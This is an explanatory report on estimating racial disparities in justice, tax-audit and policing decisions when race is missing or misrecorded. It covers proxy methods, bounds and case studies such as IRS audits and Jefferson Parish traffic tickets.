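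| Method of guessing gender | Correct guesses | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 points |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 points |

The least accurate method in this table came closest to the true gap. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that even the most accurate classifier possible can produce an estimated gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero, if its predictions of group membership match the decisions being studied.

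The way mistakes are split between groups affects the measured gap, even when the mistakes are unrelated to the decision. Suppose a classifier guesses the race of 100 Black and 100 white people and gets 40 wrong. If it mislabels 20 people from each group, the attenuation factor is 0.6, and a true gap of 20 points is measured as 12. If all 40 mistakes are in one group, the factor is 0.71 and the measured gap is 14.3 points. Awasthi and colleagues found that in some conditions the best classifier for measuring a gap is the one with the most uneven errors.

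McCartan and colleagues advise analysts to focus on calibration instead of accuracy. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people assigned a 70% probability of being Black are Black. In their North Carolina test, using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of correct guesses from 76% to 80% but improved the disparity estimates only slightly. Calibration isn't enough by itself, though, because the probabilities in the one-neighbourhood example are perfectly calibrated and weighting still misses most of the gap.

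### Names and neighbourhoods in justice data

Justice data can violate the calibration assumption because defendants are not a random sample of residents. Suppose a neighbourhood is half Black and half white, and police arrest Black residents at three times the white rate. Three-quarters of its defendants will be Black, but BISG would start from the residents' share of one half. The error would carry over to every estimator that uses those probabilities. McCartan and colleagues recommend starting from the racial mix of the people under study where analysts know it, but a court with no race records would need another source for that information.

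Weighting is more promising for a risk tool's flags than for judges' decisions. People with the same inputs get the same flag whatever their race, so the covariance is zero if the race probabilities take account of every input to the tool. Standard BISG leaves out inputs such as age and criminal record, so the court would need a more detailed model of race. Even that model might not give accurate false positive rates, because race can still be related to rearrest among people with the same inputs.

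How plausible BIRDiE's surname assumption is depends on what officials know when they make a decision. A police officer often sees a driver before learning the driver's name, so the assumption is more plausible for the decision to stop a car than for decisions made after the officer reads the licence. A prosecutor may read a name in a file without seeing the person, and a judge usually knows the name and sees the person. Surnames can also reflect national origin within broad groups such as Asian and Hispanic, and officials may treat people of different origins differently.

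The detention figures in the one-neighbourhood example fit another explanation. Suppose the judge decides from paperwork and reacts only to surnames, detaining 36% of defendants in the first half of the file and 24% in the second, regardless of race. The true detention rates are then 33.6% for Black defendants and 26.4% for white defendants. Weighting's estimate of 7.2 points is correct, and the 20 points from solving BIRDiE's equations is nearly three times the true gap. If the judge reacts to both race and surname, both estimates may be wrong. The file is the same in all these cases, so the court would need outside evidence about how the judge makes decisions to choose a single figure. Without that evidence, it would have to report a range.

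## Bounds on a disparity when the errors are unknown

The court can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit its file without knowing how the judge in the one-neighbourhood example makes decisions. These bounds are more informative than a directional claim, because they limit the size of the gap, and they need fewer assumptions than a point estimate. Statisticians call this partial identification.

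### Two datasets that nobody can join

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2021), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an analyst with two datasets. One, such as the census, links race to names and addresses. The other, such as a court's file, links names and addresses to decisions. Neither contains both race and decisions, and the analyst can't match individuals between them. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such data cannot determine the racial gap in decisions unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision.

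The one-neighbourhood file shows how wide the range can be. It covers 1,000 defendants, divided into halves by surname.

| | First half | Second half | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| White defendants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Detained defendants | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Fewest Black defendants who could be detained | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Most Black defendants who could be detained | 180 | 100 | 280 |

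The first half contains only 100 white defendants, so at least 80 of the 180 detained people must be Black, and all 180 could be. In the second half, all 120 detained people could be white, and at most 100 could be Black. In general, for people with the same name and address data:

fewest = number detained − number of white defendants (or zero, if that is negative)

most = number detained or number of Black defendants, whichever is smaller

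The gap could be as low as −28 percentage points, if the judge detained 16% of Black defendants and 44% of white defendants, or as high as 52 points, if the judge detained 56% and 4%. The file therefore doesn't show which group the judge detained at a higher rate. Both earlier estimates, 7.2 points from weighting and 20 points from BIRDiE's equations, lie within this range.

Better predictors of race would narrow the range, but more records of the same kind would not. If the surnames gave probabilities of 98% and 2% instead of 80% and 20%, and the judge still detained 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, the range for the gap would be 15.2 to 23.2 points. A court that accepts gaps of up to 5 points could then conclude that this one was too large without settling on a single estimate.

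Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range included both the true gap in approval rates and zero. Sampling error added little to the uncertainty. When they used income alone, they narrowed the range slightly by assuming that the racial mix among approved applicants and the mix among rejected applicants each change only gradually with income. The narrower range showed that white applicants' approval rate was higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but not how large any gap was.

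The bounds were more useful for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The data on 4,891 patients included genetic variants that help predict both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. But even with the genetic data, the bounds did not show whether the algorithm served Black or white patients better, and a court usually has much weaker predictors of race.

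*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) finds the bounds by computer search. In its example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a public dataset links occupation to ethnicity. The search tries up to 10,000 ways of combining the two datasets and calculates the gap each implies. The bounds contained the true gap in all 25,000 simulated cases, even when the two datasets described somewhat different populations. On average, the bounds were 57 points apart.

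The average of all the possible gaps can also be used as a point estimate. Its errors nearly cancelled out across the simulations but had a standard deviation of 15 points, so it could be far off in any one case. The range itself can still be useful. In a test on the Adult census data, every possible ratio between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The search handled only three yes-or-no variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as analysts add more.

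### Two estimates that err in opposite directions

An analyst can get a narrower range by adding an assumption that is weaker than those behind a point estimate. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combine the weighted estimate with the least-squares estimate, which they call linear. In a large file, the two differ from the true gap as follows:

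weighted estimate = true gap − (average covariance of race and decision among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of race)

linear estimate = true gap + (average covariance of probability and decision among people of the same race) ÷ (variance of the probability)

If both covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates. The weighted estimate is the lower bound when both covariances are positive and the upper bound when both are negative.

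Suppose the judge in the one-neighbourhood example reacts to both race and surname. Within each half of the file, the detention rate is 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Among defendants of the same race, it is 6 points higher in the first half than in the second. The true gap is then 13.6 points, which lies between the weighted estimate of 7.2 and the linear estimate of 20.

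The method fails if the two covariances have opposite signs. Suppose the judge favours Black defendants by 10 points within each half, but detains people from the first half much more often than people of the same race from the second. The file could contain the same totals, and the estimates would still be 7.2 and 20 points, but the true gap would be 0.8 points.

A small sample of people whose race is known can show whether the signs match. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* tested this on models that predicted voter turnout in six southern states. In each state, the researchers used the self-reported race of 1,500 voters to check the signs, then calculated the two estimates for 150,000 voters. The resulting ranges were on average 3.8 times, and at most 5.5 times, narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. The new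 ranges almost always showed the direction of the gap, while the older method's ranges consistently included everything from −50 to 50 points.

The improvement was smaller on the COMPAS data, where the new ranges were 1.69 times narrower on average and at most 2.04 times narrower. The researchers also used the known race of a much larger share of people there, 613 of 1,226 defendants. In a small sample, a covariance can appear to have the wrong sign by chance.

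An analyst who knew the race of 1,500 randomly chosen voters could instead estimate the gap directly. If a third of them were Black, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The two-estimate method is more useful when the people whose race is known are not typical of the rest, because the covariances may have the same signs for those people as for the rest even if the size of the gap differs.

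### Racial disparities in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They combined these probabilities with about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed.

To check the signs of the two covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race. Among taxpayers with similar estimated probabilities of being Black, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Among taxpayers of the same race, it audited those with higher estimated probabilities more often. Both covariances were therefore positive.

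The estimated gap between the Black and non-Black audit rates was 0.81 percentage points with the weighted estimator and 1.34 points with the linear one. Both are large relative to the overall audit rate of 0.54%, and they imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Kallus and colleagues' bounds could not show which group had the higher rate, because audits are so rare that, in many neighbourhoods, the people audited could all have been Black or all non-Black.

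The narrower range requires the signs to be the same nationally as among the matched North Carolina voters, and the race probabilities to be right on average. Elzayn and colleagues found some evidence that these probabilities were too low among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, and tried several corrections.

The credit was important in explaining the disparity. Among people who claimed it, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. They selected Black claimants more often than others when they chose those who had overclaimed the most in credits, but less often when they chose those who had underpaid the most total tax, including tax on unreported business income.

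In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings, which he summarised as an audit rate for Black taxpayers "three to five times" that of non-Black taxpayers. Mizelle's CNN report on the letter quoted him as saying that the agency's initial findings also pointed to a higher rate, but that it needed to do more research. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Readout of Briefing with IRS Commissioner Werfel*, he confirmed the disparity and said the IRS had begun changing its selection algorithms.

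The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes one of the changes. The IRS had been selecting a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns, even though late filers differ from early ones. It now adjusts the selection as returns arrive, to find the most productive cases. Fortune (2024) quoted Werfel as saying the agency had also acted to "dramatically reduce" audits of people claiming the credit.

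Fortune also reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of claims for the credit but received 43% of the related audits. Those shares imply an audit rate about 2.8 times that of other claimants, close to the bottom of the study's range. The IRS did not need to know whether the true figure was nearer 3 or 5 before deciding to act.

### Bounding a change directly

An analyst may be able to show that a reform reduced a disparity even if the range of possible disparities before the reform overlaps the range after it. Some of the unknown facts may be the same before and after, which can rule out many combinations of a value from one range with a value from the other, perhaps including all those in which the disparity grew.

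Suppose a court runs two risk tools on the same 1,000 defendants. The first half of the file has 450 Black and 50 white defendants, and the second half has 50 Black and 450 white. The old tool flags 280 people in the first half and 50 in the second. The new tool flags the same people, except for 120 in the first half.

| | Smallest possible gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 26 points | 66 points |
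| New tool | 2 points | 42 points |
| Reduction, from subtracting the ranges | −16 points | 64 points |
| Reduction, calculated directly | 4 points | 24 points |

The two tools' ranges overlap between 26 and 42 points. The new tool cannot have widened the gap by 16 points, even though subtracting the ranges suggests it could. That would require a gap of 26 points for the old tool and 42 for the new one. The old tool's gap is 26 points only if everyone it flagged in the second half is white, and the new tool's gap is 42 points only if those same people are all Black.

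The court can avoid this mistake by looking only at the people whose flags changed. At most 50 of the 120 people the new tool dropped can be white, so at least 70 must be Black. With 500 defendants of each race, the gap shrinks by 4 points if 70 of those dropped are Black and by 24 points if all 120 are. The new tool's gap is at least 2 points, so it hasn't created a larger gap in the opposite direction. The court can therefore be certain that the new tool is less unequal, even though it doesn't know the size of either tool's gap.

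If each tool flags some people that the other doesn't, the court has to count changes in both directions, and the range for the change in disparity may include zero. Kallus and colleagues point out that their method can bound combinations of disparities. The change is one such combination because it is the first disparity minus the second.

The two-estimate method can also bracket a change in the gap. Suppose the weighted and linear estimates of the gap are 7 and 20 points for the old tool, and 4 and 12 points for the new one. If the true gap lies between the estimates for each tool, the change could be anything from a 5-point increase to a 16-point reduction. Applying the method to the change itself gives a narrower range, because the weighted estimate of the reduction is 3 points and the linear estimate is 8. The true reduction lies between them if the two covariances, calculated for the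 change in people's flags, have the same sign. The court would have to check this separately, because the signs can match for each tool but differ for the change.

### When the outcome is wrong too

Bounds on a gap in false positive rates must also allow for the court not knowing how many of the people who weren't rearrested are Black. Accurate race records would solve that problem but still wouldn't show who had reoffended. Courts usually judge risk tools by rearrests, and police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime.

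Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, ask how many missed offences it would take to change a conclusion about a tool's fairness. They are most concerned about minor offences, citing surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor in arrests for violent crime.

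The main analysis assumes that police make no false arrests and that the only reoffending they miss is by white defendants. These assumptions are unrealistic, but the second can be read as representing the extra offences missed among white defendants, and the method also works without it. The analysis then covers every possible split of the missed reoffenders between people the tool flagged and people it didn't.

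In the county court's data on tool A, 400 of the 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of the 1,000 white defendants were rearrested. Suppose another 100 white defendants reoffended without being caught, so that the two groups actually reoffended at the same rate. The effect on the measured gaps depends on how many of those 100 the tool had flagged.

| Missed white reoffenders flagged by tool A | White false positive rate | False positive gap | White false negative rate | False negative gap |
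|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using arrests only | 15% | 15 points | 45% | −10 points |
| 0 of 100 | 17.5% | 12.5 points | 58.8% | −23.8 points |
| 15 of 100 | 15% | 15 points | 55% | −20 points |
| 55 of 100 | 8.3% | 21.7 points | 45% | −10 points |
| 100 of 100 | 0.8% | 29.2 points | 33.8% | 1.3 points |

Tool A flagged 15% of the white defendants who were not rearrested and 55% of those who were. If it flagged between 15% and 55% of the missed reoffenders, neither true gap is smaller than the one measured from arrests, and at least one is larger. If the police missed reoffenders at random, the tool would have flagged about 55 of the 100 they missed, and the true gap in false positive rates would be 21.7 points.

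Some people attribute COMPAS's unequal error rates to different reoffending rates in the two groups. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assuming that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which made the two groups' reoffending rates equal. For most ways of dividing those defendants between flagged and unflagged, the racial gaps were larger than the ones measured from arrests. No division eliminated both the false positive gap and the false negative gap.

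Defenders of COMPAS also argued that it was calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. A statistical test that used arrests to measure reoffending supported this. Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool would fail the test if just 20 white defendants had reoffended without being caught, provided all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. When they limited how many missed reoffenders could have any one score, the number needed to fail the test rose to 30.

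A tool that seems unfair could also turn out to be fair once missed offences are counted. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data. Judged by arrests, it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones. That disparity would disappear if the police had missed 1,001 white reoffenders with particular scores, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders. If they had missed many more, the tool could be underestimating white offenders' risk.

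These are the smallest numbers that could overturn each conclusion, and they assume the missed reoffenders fall where they have the most effect. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme patterns may be unlikely, but they are consistent with the arrest records. One common measure of accuracy is how often COMPAS ranks a white defendant who reoffended above one who did not. Judged by arrests, this figure is 69%, but if 12% of white defendants were missed reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 84%.

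The same uncertainty affects Tang and colleagues' finding about defendants with COMPAS scores of 5 or more. They found that Black defendants in this group reoffended more often than white defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points. If 3% of the white defendants in the group had reoffended without police detecting it, and none of the Black defendants had, the lower bound on this difference would fall below zero.

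A court could narrow these ranges with outside evidence about how often police catch offenders of each race. It could also test its tools on violent crime alone, where arrests may be a fairer measure, although it would have fewer cases. Comparing two tools directly would also help, because the same people reoffended without being caught whichever tool the court used. When a judge detains someone, the court also can't observe whether that person would otherwise have reoffended. Accurate race records would be enough to measure gaps in how often a tool flags people or a judge detains them, because those gaps do not depend on reoffending.

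## How often justice agencies misrecord race

US courts record nearly all white and Black defendants under the race that the defendants or their families report, but only about one in six Hispanic defendants as Hispanic. Finlay and colleagues (2024) found this by matching court and prison files, person by person, to Census Bureau data. Their working paper now appears in the book *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics in the 21st Century* (Akee, Katz and Loewenstein, 2026).

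### Matching justice files to census answers

The justice files came from the Criminal Justice Administrative Records System, a database that the University of Michigan runs with the Census Bureau. They covered 2000 to 2019, with court cases from 10 states and prison populations from 14. For a better measure of race, Finlay and colleagues used a Census Bureau file based on Social Security records, along with people's answers to the 2000 and 2010 censuses. The person or a relative had usually supplied this information.

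The researchers left out census answers from prisons, jails and other group housing. Prison staff increasingly send the Census Bureau a single file covering everyone in the facility, so a prisoner's race in the census may be a copy of the prison's own entry. The two would then match even if both were wrong. The researchers also dropped any answer the Census Bureau had edited or filled in.

When the three sources disagreed, the researchers chose the category that appeared most often. They broke ties in a fixed order: Hispanic first, then Native American, other or multiracial, Asian or Pacific Islander, then Black, and finally white. If someone was recorded as white in one census and Native American in the other, and had no Social Security entry, the study counts that person as Native American. If a court recorded the same person as white, the study counts that as an error. The rule can therefore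 make agencies look worse at recording the smaller groups than they are.

Some of the disagreement between courts and the census probably comes from people who describe themselves differently at different times. Among defendants matched to at least one census, a census answer differed from the study's final category for 4% of white people, 6% of Black people, 11% of Hispanic people, 22% of Native Americans, and 28% of Asian people and Pacific Islanders.

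A file matched to the wrong person would also look like misrecorded race. The researchers checked for this by comparing sex in the two sources, which agreed for more than 98% of people, but that test is weak because the matching process itself used sex. A better test compared census data with records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, whose applicants usually report their own race. The two sources agreed on race for 91% to 92% of people, including Medicaid recipients who had been in court or prison. Matching errors therefore can't explain most of the 17% disagreement in the court files.

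The study could match only people with a Social Security or taxpayer number, which many undocumented immigrants lack. Most of the unmatched Hispanic defendants may be in this group, and nobody knows how accurately courts recorded their race.

### Reliable labels that miss most of a group

Finlay and colleagues report both parts of an agency's accuracy. The first is the share of a group's members that the agency records correctly. The second is the purity of the recorded group, meaning the share of people recorded in the group who belong to it.

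| Group | Members whom courts record correctly | Members whom prisons record correctly | Purity in court records | Purity in prison records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 97% | 80% | 87% |
| Black | 97% | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% | 94% | 94% |
| Native American | 38% | 50% | 81% | 76% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 24% | 61% | 78% |

Courts seldom record defendants as Hispanic, so the label is usually correct even though most Hispanic defendants are recorded as something else. Of every 10,000 defendants, 1,324 were Hispanic according to the census data. Courts recorded 213 of them as Hispanic, 916 as white, 130 as Black and 65 as something else. They also recorded 13 people from other groups as Hispanic. Of the 226 people recorded as Hispanic, 94% were therefore Hispanic, but 84% of Hispanic defendants had some other label.

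Few of the people recorded as Hispanic are mislabeled. Hispanic people who are mislabeled are mostly recorded as white, and about 16% of defendants recorded as white are Hispanic. Hispanic people with any label other than Hispanic account for nearly two-thirds of the disagreements in the court files and about three-fifths of those in the prison files.

Courts rarely confuse Black and white defendants. Of the people they record as Black, 2% are white, and fewer than 2% of those they record as white are Black. A Black–white comparison can still be wrong because courts record some Hispanic defendants as white, which moves the white group's rate toward the Hispanic rate.

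How much these errors distort a Hispanic–white comparison depends on the kind of rate. If an analyst used these court files to compare how often judges detain Hispanic and white defendants, the measured gap would be about a fifth too small, assuming the errors in recorded race are unrelated to detention. If the analyst instead calculated how many Hispanic residents per 1,000 had been charged with a crime, the figure would be 83% too low.

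Accuracy also varied by place. Maryland courts recorded only 56% of white defendants as white, while the figure was above 97% in most states. Agencies generally recorded Hispanic and Native American people more accurately where more of them lived. Florida was an exception, since its courts and prisons recorded fewer than half of Hispanic people as Hispanic.

Most of the error rates changed little over the two decades, but the share of Hispanic prisoners whom prisons recorded as Hispanic rose until 2012, then fell back to its early-2000s level by 2019. An analyst who relied on prison records could mistake this for a rise and fall in Hispanic imprisonment.

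### From the arrest report to the prison file

Court files usually repeat the arresting officer's entry for race, and court staff seldom correct it. Records tend to move only from the police toward the courts, so later agencies repeat the officer's mistakes. The people Finlay and colleagues interviewed trusted court records of sex more than court records of race.

Prison staff have both a reason and an opportunity to check a prisoner's recorded race. When someone enters a state prison, staff assess security risks and assign housing. A case manager interviews the prisoner and notes any gang membership, which often follows racial lines. Prisons also keep their own databases, so staff can change an entry without going to court.

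Records made at intake are not always correct. Staff may copy information from court documents, and most states in the interviews used a risk questionnaire that does not ask about race. In Florida, the Miami Herald's *Hidden bias* (2024) identified at least 40,000 current and former prisoners with common Hispanic surnames whom the state had recorded as white, roughly a tenth of everyone in the state's prison database. One former prisoner, the son of a Cuban father and a Venezuelan mother, told the newspaper that officials had repeatedly refused to change his entry from white to Hispanic.

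Only six states supplied both court and prison records for the study, so some of the difference between 16% and 67% may come from comparing different states.

Many errors begin with the choice of categories. Federal standards long treated Hispanic origin as separate from race, so a person could be both Hispanic and white. Of the 23 state prison systems whose categories the researchers examined, only Michigan's recorded the two separately. Most of the others listed "Hispanic" as one of several races, and five supplied no information on Hispanic origin. In counts sent to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, Alabama reported no Hispanic people among its 27,181 prisoners, and Louisiana reported 64 among 28,186 (Mueller and Kluckow, *Prisoners in 2023*, 2025).

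### Revised imprisonment figures

The Bureau of Justice Statistics adjusts the states' counts for its national figures, using surveys in which prisoners report their own race. For each group, its statisticians divide the group's share of prisoners in the survey by the group's share in the agencies' records from about the same time. They then multiply the group's share in a later year's records by this ratio.

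Suppose agencies recorded 40% of prisoners as white in the year of the survey, but only 32% of prisoners called themselves white, a ratio of 0.8. If agencies recorded 42% of prisoners as white some years later, the bureau would multiply that by 0.8 and estimate that 33.6% were white.

The bureau treats multiracial prisoners differently because almost no prison system records them. It assumes that their share of the prison population is the same as in the survey. The share of state prisoners who reported two or more races rose from 3.3% in the 2004 survey to 11.3% in the 2016 survey. The bureau doesn't publish a count for this group, so its published figures by race leave out the prisoners it moves there. When it recalculated its 2015 figures using the 2016 survey, the total number of prisoners stayed the same, but the count of white prisoners fell by 48,800 and that of Black prisoners by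 26,600, while the count of Hispanic prisoners rose by 16,400.

The bureau still uses this method. According to Mueller and Kluckow, 33% of sentenced prisoners at the end of 2023 were Black, 31% white, 23% Hispanic, 2% Native American, and 1% Asian or Pacific Islander. About a tenth of prisoners were in none of the published groups.

Finlay and colleagues instead used their matched records to adjust the same state counts. For each year, they took the people recorded in each group, calculated what share belonged to each group in the census data, and redistributed the national counts in those proportions. For 2019, this moved 8% of the people recorded as white and 4% of those recorded as Black into the Hispanic group.

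| Prisoners in 2018 | Bureau's estimate | Estimate from matched records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 430,500 | 516,381 | 20% |
| Black | 461,500 | 541,163 | 17% |

The Native American imprisonment rate averaged about 45% higher than the bureau's figure from 2010 onward, and was 62% higher in 2015. By the late 2010s it was about the same as the Black rate. The Hispanic rate barely changed.

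These revisions affect some measures of disparity much more than others. The difference between the Black and white imprisonment rates in 2018 would be about 17% larger than in the bureau's figures, but the ratio between them would be about 2% smaller because both rates rise by similar proportions. The ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate would fall by about a sixth. Both sets of figures show that states imprisoned Black people at a higher rate than white people.

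The researchers give a good reason to doubt the bureau's method. If its estimates were right, people in the other or multiracial group would have the highest imprisonment rate in the country, more than three times the Black rate. Yet in income, education and employment, adults in this group are more like white and Hispanic adults than like Black adults. The 2016 survey may also have been unrepresentative, since it covered 364 of about 2,000 prisons and 30% of the prisoners selected did not respond.

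The matched records put only 0.4% of prisoners in the other or multiracial group, based largely on census answers from 2000 and 2010. More Americans have since begun to describe themselves as multiracial, and some prisoners the study counts as white or Black may now do the same. The study also applies error rates from 14 states to the whole country. The bureau probably undercounts white and Black prisoners, but by how much depends partly on which of a person's answers is used as their race.

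### Police entries and population counts

Misrecorded race in police data can hide a disparity altogether. *Effect of racial misclassification in police data on estimates of racial disparities* (Laniyonu and Donahue, 2023) compared the race officers recorded for people they had stopped with the race those people reported for themselves. The two differed in 8.5% of the police data, according to John Jay College's notice of a talk on the study. Mismatches were most common for Hispanic people, Asian people and Pacific Islanders. The most frequent mismatch was an officer recording a Hispanic person as white.

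Laniyonu and Donahue found that these entries could lead an analyst to wrongly conclude that police were no more likely to cite Hispanic people than white people. A court or police department that only wanted to know which group was worse off could therefore get the wrong answer.

They also warn against dividing police counts by census counts, because police record the race an officer perceives and the census records the race people report. When an officer records a Hispanic driver as white, the citation moves from the Hispanic count to the white count, but neither group's population count changes.

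Suppose a town has 20,000 Hispanic and 80,000 white residents. In a year, police cite 1,200 Hispanic and 3,200 white residents once each, so the Hispanic citation rate is 1.5 times the white rate.

| Share of cited Hispanic residents whom police record as white | Hispanic citations per 1,000 residents | White citations per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| 27% | 44 | 44 |
| 69% | 18.6 | 50.4 |

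If police record 320 of the Hispanic residents (27%) as white, the two rates look equal. If they record 69% as white, as courts did with Hispanic defendants in the census-linked study, the white rate looks nearly three times the Hispanic rate.

Recording errors can hide a disparity even when the overall error rate is low. The 320 wrong entries that hide the town's disparity are only 7% of its citations, less than the 8.5% mismatch in the data that Laniyonu and Donahue studied. An auditor therefore needs to know how many members of each group the police record correctly.

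An analyst can avoid mixing the two kinds of record by calculating the share of stops that end in a citation, since both numbers come from the officer's entries. If the errors are unrelated to whether the officer issues a citation, recording Hispanic drivers as white shrinks the measured gap but doesn't reverse it. In a small sample, the gap might then be too small to detect. This calculation can't show whether police stop Hispanic people too often.

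In 2020, the Florida Highway Patrol's inspector general reviewed the agency's traffic stops for bias by comparing them with county census data. The review left out Hispanic drivers because the agency's categories did not match those in the census. That avoided publishing a misleading figure, but the agency still didn't know whether its troopers were stopping Hispanic drivers disproportionately.

Better-matched categories would not have fixed the records if troopers chose the wrong category. A trooper who patrolled a majority-Hispanic Florida city recorded no drivers as Hispanic in 107 traffic cases over nearly a year, although his form had a code for Hispanic, according to WLRN's *'Data masking'?* (2026). He recorded 87 of the drivers as white, including six named Hernandez and four named Martinez. Court clerks changed at least seven of his entries from white to Hispanic, so an analyst could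 get a different result from the tickets than from the court files.

### Jefferson Parish

The most extreme known case is in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, a county next to New Orleans where 18% of residents were Hispanic in 2020. ProPublica and the public radio stations WWNO and WRKF obtained records of more than 73,000 traffic tickets that sheriff's deputies issued between 2015 and September 2020. The deputies recorded six of the drivers as Hispanic.

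Surnames show that the true number was much higher. Deputies wrote 1,065 tickets to people named Lopez, Rodriguez, Martinez, Hernandez or Garcia, and recorded none of these drivers as Hispanic. According to the census, more than 90% of Americans with each of these surnames are Hispanic. If the same was true of the ticketed drivers, these five names alone account for more than 950 tickets to Hispanic people.

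The mistakes began when deputies filled in race by hand at the roadside, usually as a single letter. The sheriff's office then sent the information to the traffic court. Court officials told reporters that they received the data and did not enter race themselves, which fits the one-way path that Finlay and colleagues describe.

Louisiana State Police issued almost 80,000 tickets in the same parish over nearly six years without recording any driver as Hispanic. A spokesperson said the agency followed a national crime database's standards, which do not list Hispanic as a race. The sheriff's office gave no explanation. Critics suspect that officers in some agencies misrecord race to hide profiling, and Luh (2022) found evidence that some Texas troopers did so. But the ticket counts alone can't show what the deputies intended.

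The records showed deputies ticketing white people roughly in proportion to their share of the parish's population, but the white total apparently included thousands of Hispanic drivers, so the true white rate must have been lower. Many surnames do not clearly indicate ethnicity and the tickets contained little information about addresses, so reporters could not tell whether deputies ticketed Hispanic drivers disproportionately, let alone by how much. The records were more useful for Black drivers, whom deputies ticketed at 1.5 times the rate expected from their share of the population.

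### Differences between officers and over time

State patrols differ widely in how often they record Hispanic drivers as Hispanic. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) examined drivers whose surnames belong mostly to Hispanic people. Officers had recorded 79% of these drivers as Hispanic in Arizona and 70% in Colorado, but only 37% in Texas. About 90% of people with such surnames identify as Hispanic, so even Arizona's officers probably misrecorded some. Comparing Hispanic stop rates between these states would therefore partly measure differences in how officers record ethnicity.

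Officers in the same state may also disagree about the same person's race. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) covers about 805,000 drivers whom state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas had stopped more than once. For 9% of them, the recorded race changed between stops, and three-quarters of those drivers were recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. If a driver's self-described race stayed the same, at least one of these differing records must have contradicted it. The true error rate could be higher, because officers can make the same mistake at every stop.

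Officers were also 0.4 percentage points more likely to search a driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic than when they recorded the same driver as white. The average search rate was 1.7%. Gera and Pierson interpret this difference as evidence of bias against drivers whom officers see as Hispanic. The finding also means analysts can't assume that differences between recorded and self-reported race are unrelated to searches.

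Even the distinction between Black and white, which is usually recorded reliably, can become less accurate for a time. *Crisis Control through Administrative Records*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, matched 735,166 Florida traffic stops to drivers' voter records, which include self-reported race. Officers' entries for Black and white drivers mostly agreed with the voter records, but from early 2012 until 2014, officers recorded more Black drivers as white. The increase followed the killing in Florida of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, which drew national attention to race and policing there. An analyst comparing recorded stops of Black drivers in 2011 and 2013 could have seen a decline that came partly from the change in recording.

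## Race records that are false, missing or dependent on the outcome

Police departments often check for biased searches with the hit-rate test, which compares how often searches of each racial group find drugs, weapons or other contraband. If officers search Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, a larger share of the searches of Hispanic drivers should find nothing. But officers write the records themselves, and recording failed searches of Hispanic drivers as searches of white drivers can reverse the result.

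Suppose troopers search 100 Hispanic and 100 white drivers and find contraband on 30 of the Hispanic drivers and 35 of the white ones.

| | Hispanic hit rate | White hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 30 of 100 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| 25 failed Hispanic searches recorded as white | 30 of 75 (40%) | 35 of 125 (28%) |
| 20 typical Hispanic searches recorded as white | 24 of 80 (30%) | 41 of 120 (34%) |

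The correct records suggest bias against Hispanic drivers. Moving 25 failed searches to the white column makes the bias appear to run against white drivers, and moving 8 would have been enough. In the last row, the troopers mislabel successful and failed searches at the same rate, and the gap shrinks but does not reverse.

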